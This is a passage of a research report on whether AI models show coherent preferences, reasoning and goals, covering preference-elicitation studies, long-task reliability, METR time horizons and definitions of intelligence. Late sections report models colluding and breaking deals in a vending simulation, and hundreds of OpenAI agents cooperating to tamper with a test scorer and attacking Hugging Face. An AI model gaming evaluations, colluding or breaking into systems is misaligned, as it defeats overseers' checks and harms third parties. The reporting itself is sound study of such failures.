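The best-known claim about preferences, from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), is more optimistic. The researchers wrote down 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes. The 23 models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some very small ones. Here, "prefers" means only that a model tends to choose an outcome.

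Because a model's answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each outcome has a score that varies around an average, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher score at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average score, σ² measures how much the score varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the kayak has an average of 1, the job at McDonald's has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model will choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers found the scores that best fitted some of a model's choices, then checked how well those scores predicted the rest. They would predict badly if many of the choices went in circles.

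The fit improved steadily with models' scores on MMLU, which the researchers used to measure capability. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with a quarter for random answers. More capable models also valued gambles more closely in line with expected utility theory. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems of their own, some of them alarming. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

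### Order, wording and "neither"

Critics pointed out that some models often choose the option labelled A, whatever it is. Averaging over both orders of the options hides this, because a model that always answers "A" appears to have no preference. Mazeika and colleagues replied that this is the right result, since a model with no preference still has to give an answer. When they offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it chose A in both orders. It always chose the car over $1,000, and always chose $10,000 over the car. Averaging also made the scores predict choices much better.

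This explains the car example well, so order effects don't show that a model lacks preferences. One critic suggested treating the label as part of what the model is choosing, so that researchers could calculate how much money GPT-4o would give up to answer "A". That would be a useful addition, because a user who asks only once sees a single answer that may depend on the order, not the average.

Results on whether wording changes models' preferences are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions inside logs of software work. The rankings given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. But when a critic reworded the question so that only one of the two outcomes would happen, the same models showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. One of the researchers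 replied that the new wording described different states of the world, but accepted that the models had no single utility function. The researcher also reported that letting a model reason first brought the exchange rates between different people's lives much closer to one-to-one.

Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have preferences that it doesn't express when a neutral answer is available. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two scales for asking GPT-4o about the value of lives in different countries. GPT-4o rated the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked the countries on a four-point scale without one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their preferences and included "equal preference" and "depends" as possible answers. The share of responses that used one of these two answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent across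 the models.

A forced choice can still reveal a preference. A guest who says tea and coffee are equally welcome, but takes tea every time, probably slightly prefers tea. A model might likewise say that all lives are equal because its developers trained it to. But a method that doesn't allow "neither" can't test for completeness, because a model with gaps in its preferences, like the agent in Thornley's argument, would have to answer as if it had none. The strength of the measured preferences is also suspect, since a slight lean towards one country is very different from a willingness to let ten people die to save one.

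### Several rankings in one model

Another objection is that the choices may not come from a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, compare 50 items in each of four areas: moral dilemmas about a runaway car, jokes, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms.

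Researchers tested whether models' choices follow a rule that holds if each item has a fixed score and the same kind of random noise affects every choice. Under this rule, a model that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke the rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the question fixed.

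This doesn't automatically refute Mazeika and colleagues, whose method lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A nearly always beats B, but C's score varies widely. C will then sometimes beat A, so A can beat C less often than it beats B, even though each item has a steady average. But noise of this kind, however large, can't make a model's usual choices go in a circle, as those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B did in one of the car dilemmas. It usually sacrificed a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete.

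Chawla and colleagues suggested that a model contains several consistent rankings, and that different rankings may decide different answers. Together, the rankings can produce circular preferences, just as a committee can vote for A over B, B over C and C over A even though each member ranks the options consistently. A statistical model with up to five rankings often predicted unseen choices better than one with a single ranking, especially for moral dilemmas and half-lives. Chawla and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent evidence that these rankings exist inside the models, and that errors affecting several comparisons at once could look similar.

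### Replications on newer models

Consistency also rose with capability in a test that avoids some of these problems. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, chose between questions people had asked online, or between pieces of professional work, and then had to start on the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and made fewer circular choices. Several models still strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, a bias the researchers estimated and removed. The paper also cites concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in such choices.

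In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted scores predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of unseen choices. Some of this accuracy may be easy to achieve, because many of the outcomes involved numbers of lives saved, and a model that simply preferred larger numbers would be quite predictable.

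Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affected the quality of the models' work. They told each model that if its essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. Judges who didn't know about the outcomes compared the results. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Urging the model to make an effort had a much larger effect, producing the better work 76.8 per cent of the time. Offering to fund something harmful did make the work worse, so the models were not simply ignoring the sponsor.

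When researchers force models to choose between options and average over the order in which the options appear, a ranking predicts most of the choices of capable models, and the predictions improve as models become more capable. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that each model has one set of values that stays the same across contexts and guides what it does. The most capable model tested was GPT 5.4, and developers have since released stronger ones.

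### Where the inconsistencies may come from

Some inconsistency arises because assistants pick their words partly at random. But Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the amount of randomness barely affected GPT-4o's average scores. Chance can explain why a model picks the athlete today and the executive tomorrow, but not why it usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Prompt wording can matter much more. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which formatting changes alone moved results by up to 76 percentage points, and reordering the answers moved them by 13 to 75 per cent. The paper re-examined a claim that OpenAI's reasoning models are more willing than its other models to sacrifice one person to save several. In the standard dilemma about a runaway trolley, GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, made that choice 99 per cent of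 the time. Phrasing a dilemma as a request for advice ("Should I…?") can also make a model refuse or tell users what they want to hear, and a researcher could easily mistake either reaction for a moral view.

A model can also play many characters. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer their questions as various American politicians. Its rankings correlated at 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce several quite different sets of preferences, each fairly consistent. Chawla and colleagues think something similar happens without instructions, because models learn from the writing of millions of people who disagree. The experiment with politicians doesn't establish this, because a model that can play different characters when told to doesn't necessarily switch between them otherwise.

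Missing knowledge is a more likely cause of inconsistency when the question has a right answer. When comparing US cities by size, one version of DeepSeek-R1 seemed to use several rankings. Denver, the 19th largest city, came third in some of them and 41st in the most common one. The model ranked most cities consistently, so its errors came from confusion about particular places. Ignorance can also make a model look more consistent. For comparisons of half-lives, Chawla and colleagues suspected that some models had a single ranking because they knew too little to be confused, while others knew just enough to form conflicting rankings.

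Better training could affect these causes differently. It should fill gaps in knowledge, but it may also teach a model more characters to play. Results for two Google models are mixed. Gemma 3 12B appeared to use about two rankings for the moral dilemmas, while the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B appeared to use one. For jokes, the number rose from one to about three.

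## Whether present models can keep reasoning together over long tasks

A model that ranks jokes three different ways might still be good at moving billing records, as long as each step fits the steps before it. Long tasks test this inferential coherence. They also test goal persistence, because a model that stops pursuing its goal after an hour won't finish a day's work.

### Small errors in long chains

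Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ, and the number of steps it completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

A model that is right 99 per cent of the time lasts 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent it lasts 693.

Pessimists and optimists draw different lessons from this. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that a long enough chain will probably contain an error, however small the chance of one at each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that raising accuracy at each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like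 a tiny improvement on a test of single questions, but makes the chain a model can be expected to complete without error ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues then checked whether the steps are independent. They gave models a list that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models answered directly, without reasoning first, even the best one (Qwen3 32B) failed more than half its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fail that often.

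The model's accuracy fell over the task, which could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. At the hundredth turn, accuracy was a little lower than at the start even when the record was perfect, and it dropped further the more errors the record contained. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. Very large models did well with a long record that was correct, but they too did worse when it contained errors.

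So the steps are not independent, and these models do worse than the formula predicts. But the reasoning versions of Qwen3 showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Training by reward may have led them to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. They may also have avoided the effect by ignoring their earlier answers, which never came up in their written reasoning, but that would work poorly for tasks that build on earlier results. It is unclear whether something like self-conditioning happens within one long stretch of reasoning, where Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more as the reasoning gets longer.

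The formula's other assumption, that one mistake ruins everything, is too pessimistic. The assistant with the billing records recovered from its mistake. A model that makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine out of ten of those errors does as well as one that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the first paper on METR's time horizons, says models can complete longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

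### The Tower of Hanoi

A few months before Sinha and colleagues published their results, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, a group must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who can be left with whom.

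The models solved the small versions but failed at seven or eight disks, breaking the rules or returning to earlier positions. They also wrote much less reasoning when the puzzles became too large for them. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models' apparent reasoning was not robust.

*The Illusion of Thinking* has a good reply to critics who suspected that the models ran out of room to write the answer. Eight disks need only 255 moves, well within the limit, and the models usually went wrong at around the fortieth. But early failures don't show that a model has no method. A model that made each move correctly 98 per cent of the time would go wrong by the thirty-fourth move in about half its attempts. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the right plan for many moves at first, and conclude that they failed at carrying it out.

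*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a shorter answer. Instead of listing the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, they had to write a program that would print them. Several leading models did so with very high accuracy. The comment calls these tests preliminary, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorized. But the tests do show that the models could state the method. That makes the original failure more interesting for inferential coherence, because the fortieth move didn't follow from a rule the model could write down.

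The same comment argues that the number of moves needed to solve a puzzle is a bad measure of its difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes almost no thought, while a puzzle with a much shorter solution may require searching through many possibilities. A model could therefore make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and fail at a shorter planning problem.

The study also mistakenly included some puzzles that had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes. The models' failures on those puzzles should not count against them, but this doesn't affect the results for the disk puzzle, which always has a solution.

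Later models have completed well over a few hundred steps, at least on simpler work. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of words that stood for numbers, all at once, and measured how many numbers each model could add correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5, released two months after the Apple paper, managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result requires an error rate of about one step in 10,000. Adding numbers is easier than moving disks, because no sum is against the rules and the numbers can be added in any order. Still, GPT-5 had to carry out the steps itself, so its result is better evidence against a general collapse than a program that prints the moves.

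### How long a task models can finish

METR tests models on tasks that are more like real work than puzzles and sums are, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do the tasks, records how long each one takes them, and has each model attempt the same tasks six times. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time.

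METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a model's time horizon is not how long it can work unattended. Models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems also do not count as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. Success at such tasks is good evidence of inferential coherence.

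Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But METR's range of uncertainty for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

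The horizons are much shorter at 80 per cent success than at 50 per cent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both figures from METR's data. Under the formula for independent steps, a model with the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work would have an 80 per cent horizon that is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32 per cent, of its 50 per cent horizon.

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon if errors came at a steady rate |
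|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

All these figures are uncertain, but the measured horizons at 80 per cent are well below the predicted ones, probably because tasks of the same length differ in other ways. METR reports that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that fails a task every time probably lacks some ability the task needs, rather than making a chance error along the way. A time horizon therefore reflects both what a model can do and how long it can keep doing it, and only the second concerns coherence.

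Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50 per cent success does not address reliability, and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 per cent. METR expects a similar trend at 99 per cent, but says that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Marcus is right about what matters to users, because a firm would not give its billing records to an assistant that ruins them half the time. But the horizons at 80 per cent have been rising too, so the improvement isn't confined to lucky successes.

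### Longer tasks, and messier ones

METR has since added harder tasks and published the new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The precise lengths are less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could put the task lengths off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

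Steady doubling of the time horizon also doesn't mean that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do is rising steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

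The new evaluations also included work that a computer can't easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are failures of judgement but not necessarily of coherence, since the parts of a useless test can still fit together. But an AGI would have to do plenty of this kind of work, so the failures limit what we can infer about an AGI from a long time horizon.

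Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap is large in ordinary work too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models complete much shorter tasks there than METR's trend implies. He also says that the length of real OpenAI tasks that models complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had extrapolated. METR itself had found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is checked automatically.

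Part of the explanation may be whether models find out about their mistakes. When a test fails, a model learns that something is wrong and can go back. In a messy project it may get no such warning, so the mistake stays and later steps depend on it. If so, models can sustain long chains of reasoning partly because they keep getting outside feedback. People also rely on feedback when they write tests and ask colleagues to check their work, so this isn't a reason to dismiss what models achieve.

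### A year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench, made by the AI safety company Andon Labs, tests coherence over a longer period than most benchmarks do. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the simulation covers a year and some suppliers try to cheat. The model must handle many millions of fragments of text over that year. Its score is the average of five runs.

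In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a version of the vending simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models were competing for the same customers, so this figure may not be comparable with scores from models running a business alone. It does suggest that a model can manage stock and prices for a simulated year and come out ahead.

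The balance is a weaker measure of whether a model was consistent along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that the competitors agree on a minimum price, and soon afterwards it sold below that price. It might have lost track of its own proposal. Or it might have wanted the others to keep their prices high while it undercut them, which would be dishonest but coherent. The two explanations call for different remedies.

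### Whether the written reasoning does the work

The reasoning a model writes before it acts could mislead us about such questions, because it may not be how the model decided what to do. Similarly, a pupil can find an answer in the back of the book and then write a coherent derivation that leads to it.

On long calculations, models clearly depend on the reasoning they write out. When Sinha and colleagues tested models on adding many numbers at once, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps if it had to answer directly, whereas R1, the reasoning version, could carry out more than 100. The text presumably stores intermediate results that the model can't otherwise keep. Their experiments with altered records also show that earlier text affects later output, at least in models without special training in reasoning, even when those models work step by step.

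Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50 per cent horizon without written reasoning at 15 to 40 minutes, which is the probable range, though it could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The horizon was hard to estimate because Astra had solved nearly all the tasks in the test. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

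That is still far short of the working week that Astra manages with reasoning, although the tasks were different. For a job that long, a model probably has to do some of its thinking in writing. But between two written lines, it might now do reasoning that would take a person half an hour. A model can also rely on incomplete notes. If GPT-5.6 Sol had calculated in writing what each price would earn, the calculation could have determined the price it chose without including its reason for proposing a minimum price.

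### An aim that hundreds of agents shared

In these tests someone gives the model its goal, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is evidence about a goal that nobody assigned. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined what OpenAI's agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

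About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test helped each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The goal they stated most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some sought solutions to particular tasks, or access that the whole group could use.

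This is strong evidence that present models can pursue an unintended goal together for days. A co-author of the hot mess study had expected such goals to differ between copies of a model, but here hundreds of agents cooperated, and each agent's actions made sense as part of the common effort.

It is much weaker evidence that the model has a stable goal of its own. The agents all started with tasks from the same test, so they had a common aim before any of them cheated. In a discussion of the report on LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader was surprised that no agents with other tasks seemed to have taken part. Their absence is what one would expect if the shared aim came from the test. Another reader said the report estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, so many agents could pass only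 by cheating. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it.

The case therefore fits 1a3orn's suggestion that people should expect coherent processes more than coherent minds, though this process was made up of hundreds of runs. That makes the suggestion less comforting than it first seemed, because if a common task and a way to cooperate are enough to produce a shared aim, the aim can do harm without being present in the model beforehand.

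The investigation could not settle where the aim came from. It covered a single week, and its agreed scope was limited to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted inquiries into such incidents to examine the "motives" behind them and how training had produced those motives. A useful experiment would give the same model an unrelated task that it could pass honestly, along with the same opportunity to cheat. If it still went looking for the scorer, the aim would seem to come from the model and not just from the test. But most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI has since deactivated and closed to researchers.

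## Whether machine intelligence can be defined as coherent reasoning

So far, this report has treated coherence as something a machine intelligence might have or lack. Another approach is to define a machine intelligence as a machine capable of coherent reasoning. On a strict reading of that definition, predicting an intelligent but incoherent machine is a contradiction.

No one seems to have defined machine intelligence as coherent reasoning in exactly those words. *The Recursive Coherence Principle* (2025) comes close by calling coherence "the minimal condition" for intelligence, where coherence means that each step of reasoning preserves the meaning of what the reasoning is about. But something could meet a minimal condition and still lack other things intelligence requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that intelligence is the capacity to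 think "extensively and well", and adds that thinking well requires suitable concepts and true representations as well as correct reasoning.

### What the proposal has going for it

Many definitions avoid saying what intelligence is. IEEE's *Machine Intelligence* lists tasks that require cognition when people do them, including reasoning, learning, perception and understanding language. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, quotes Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Neither helps a reader who doesn't already know what intelligence is. Defining machine intelligence as coherent reasoning at least names an ability, and it doesn't depend on what a thinker is made of. Rapaport quotes a thought experiment about visitors from space who impress people with their mathematics and poetry but turn out to contain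 only a mixture of gases, and such visitors could still reason coherently.

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a deeper reason to connect minds with coherence. A traveller learning an unknown language without an interpreter might see a speaker look out at the rain and say a short sentence, and guess that it means "it's raining". In guessing this, the traveller assumes that the speaker believes it is raining. If the speaker might just as well believe that the sun is shining, or believe both, the sentence could mean anything. The traveller has to work out what the speaker means and believes at the same time, and can only do so by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and fit together. Davidson thought this assumption was more than convenient because, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises his view, isolated "beliefs" that didn't fit together wouldn't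 really be beliefs.

Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion by thinking about prediction. Someone playing against a chess program usually can't predict its moves by tracing its code. It is easier to treat the program as wanting to win and knowing where the pieces are, and then work out what it ought to do. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour this method predicts well. The method assumes the system will act rationally on its beliefs and desires, so it fails for anything too incoherent.

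The philosopher Stephen Stich made the obvious reply to Dennett, that people have beliefs and are often irrational. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda to their subjects, most of whom judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This breaks a rule of probability, but it would be strange to conclude that the subjects had no beliefs about Linda.

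Davidson and Dennett can answer that such a mistake only makes sense against a background of reasonable beliefs. Anyone who says the subjects misjudged Linda has to assume that they know what a bank is and think of Linda as one person with one job. This is convincing, but it leaves a weak requirement, much like Cherniak's minimal rationality. Young children meet it, and perhaps dogs do too, so it doesn't tell us what would make a machine intelligent.

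The argument also applies only to machines that have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that an AI's intelligence might come from a mechanism without belief-like states. It would then be very different from human intelligence, and rules for coherent belief would not apply to it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* suggests how researchers could check whether something they have found inside a language model is a belief. It should stay the same when they reword the sentence, and it should fit with what the model represents about logically related sentences.

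### Coherent machines that aren't intelligent

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof and checks whether each line follows from earlier ones. It never accepts an invalid step, yet few people would call it intelligent. Arguably it doesn't reason, since somebody else supplies the proof, but it is easy to write a program that takes valid steps of its own, starting from "it is raining" and deriving "it is raining and it is raining", and so on for ever. In 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program called the Logic Theorist, which could prove elementary theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, nearly everyone who learned of it thought it a remarkable achievement. Its steps were no more valid than those of the program about rain, but it was impressive because it found steps that led to the theorem it was trying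 to prove.

A thermostat never changes its goal, and its choices don't go in circles. The definition excludes it only because it doesn't reason, so the word "coherent" doesn't help to exclude it.

A machine that says "yes" to every question has an error-incoherence of zero, but it would agree both that the Nile is longer than the Amazon and that the Amazon is longer than the Nile. If it instead said "I don't know" to every question, it would never contradict itself but would be just as useless.

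A more troubling example is a machine whose reasoning is elaborate and consistent but out of touch with the world. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) distinguishes coherence from grounding, which is how well a chain of reasoning corresponds to physical reality. Suppose a machine blames every car fault on damp. It explains dead headlights by damp in the wiring and a noisy engine by damp in the fuel. Each explanation supports the others, but the machine hardly ever fixes a car. The paper argues that coherence makes such failures harder to see, because a bad diagnosis can be explained as coherently as a good one.

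### Intelligent reasoners who aren't coherent

The logician Gottlob Frege spent years trying to derive arithmetic from a few axioms of logic. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Frege was obviously intelligent, even though his beliefs on the subject he knew best had been inconsistent.

Ranking minds by coherence also gives strange results. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared people's and language models' agreement with statements of realism, the view that successful theories describe the world as it is, and instrumentalism, the opposing view that theories are tools for prediction. The coherence score ran from 0 for agreeing at random to 50 for accepting everything on one side and rejecting everything on the other. Models scored 7.7 points higher than physicists and 5.0 points higher than philosophers of science. These gaps don't establish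 that the models were more intelligent or had thought harder about science, because a physicist who believes in electrons but regards some more speculative theory as merely useful could lose points for a sensible opinion.

Language models provide another kind of counterexample. Some break the rules of probability from one conversation to the next but can match an ideal reasoner on a difficult problem within one conversation. Denying that these models are intelligent would require another word for the ability they use to solve the problem.

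Each sense of coherence has its own counterexamples:

| Sense of coherence | Has it without being intelligent | Lacks it despite being intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief coherence | A machine that says "I don't know" to everything | Frege in 1901 |
| Preference coherence | A thermostat | A shopper whose preferences among three sofas go in a circle |
| Inferential coherence | The program that reasons about rain | A traveller who works out when to leave and then leaves late |
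| Goal persistence | A thermostat | Someone who changes career every few years |
| Low error-incoherence | A machine that says "yes" to everything | A mathematician whose few mistakes are all different |

### Being able to and doing it reliably

The definition requires a machine to be *capable* of coherent reasoning. A person can be capable of swimming two kilometres even if they rarely swim. If a machine likewise needs to reason coherently only occasionally, then Frege would qualify, and so would many present models. But pessimists such as Sohl-Dickstein could then accept the definition and still expect a superintelligence to sabotage itself most of the time.

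A definition that requires a machine to reason coherently nearly every time excludes most of the pessimists' machines, but it also excludes people. A compromise would be to require coherence under the conditions in which the machine does its work, so that whether it counted as intelligent would depend on its job. For example, a model that is consistent only when it is asked all the related questions in one conversation may be good enough for writing a report, but not for answering a million customers separately.

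### No true superintelligence

Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would not ignore an obvious mistake in its goals. A reader of the essay on LessWrong objected that this sounded like the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, which makes a claim true by definition. For example, someone claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears of a Scotsman who does, and replies that no *true* Scotsman does. The reader asked whether Loosemore would dismiss a machine that caused a catastrophe by ignoring such a mistake as "not a true AI".

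Loosemore replied with an example. Suppose one person says a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, and another says no true sea slug could have done it. The second person commits no fallacy, because there are good reasons to think sea slugs can't bite through bone. Loosemore said he too had given reasons, by showing that a machine with such a contradiction in its design could not be as intelligent as the story required. The reader found this reassuring but still wondered whether the discussion was stretching the word "intelligence" too far. Another participant defended Loosemore, saying that no competent researcher would build a machine that kept its goals separate from its knowledge, and that this wasn't a matter of definition either.

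Loosemore is right that his argument isn't just a play on words. People can examine a sea slug's mouth, but he had no similar evidence that machines which ignore such conflicts stay weak. METR caught capable models cheating, which suggests that such machines don't stay weak. If a machine did put everyone on a dopamine drip, refusing to call it a superintelligence wouldn't make it any easier to stop.

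He also accused his opponents of choosing a convenient definition. In a version of the essay that the think tank IEET published, he argued that anyone defining intelligence should start with what seven billion people already do. He complained that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had dismissed this in favor of a definition that let them call a "super-optimizing" machine intelligent, however badly its design contradicted itself.

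Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object more generally to settling open empirical questions by definition. They were discussing whether a machine needs humanlike processes to get humanlike results, but their objection also applies to coherence. If everyone agreed to call a machine intelligent only if it reliably reasoned coherently, the hot mess theory would be false by definition, but Sohl-Dickstein could restate it as a prediction that the most powerful machines won't be intelligent. The definition also wouldn't reduce the damage done by a machine that got distracted while running a nuclear power plant.

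### Four rival definitions

Legg and Hutter begin *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with everyday uses of the word. People call a friend intelligent for getting an A in calculus, and they may say the same of a cat that has learned to hide when someone mentions the vet. Coherent reasoning describes the friend better than the cat. Legg and Hutter instead define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

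Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, Υ is its intelligence, and the sum includes every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Nobody can calculate K in general, so researchers can only estimate an agent's score.

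The formula has no term for coherence. An agent with contradictory beliefs scores lower only if the contradictions reduce its reward. The agent with the highest possible score would always choose the action with the highest expected reward, which makes it an expected utility maximiser, but it would need unlimited computing power. The formula doesn't determine how coherent a real agent with a good score has to be.

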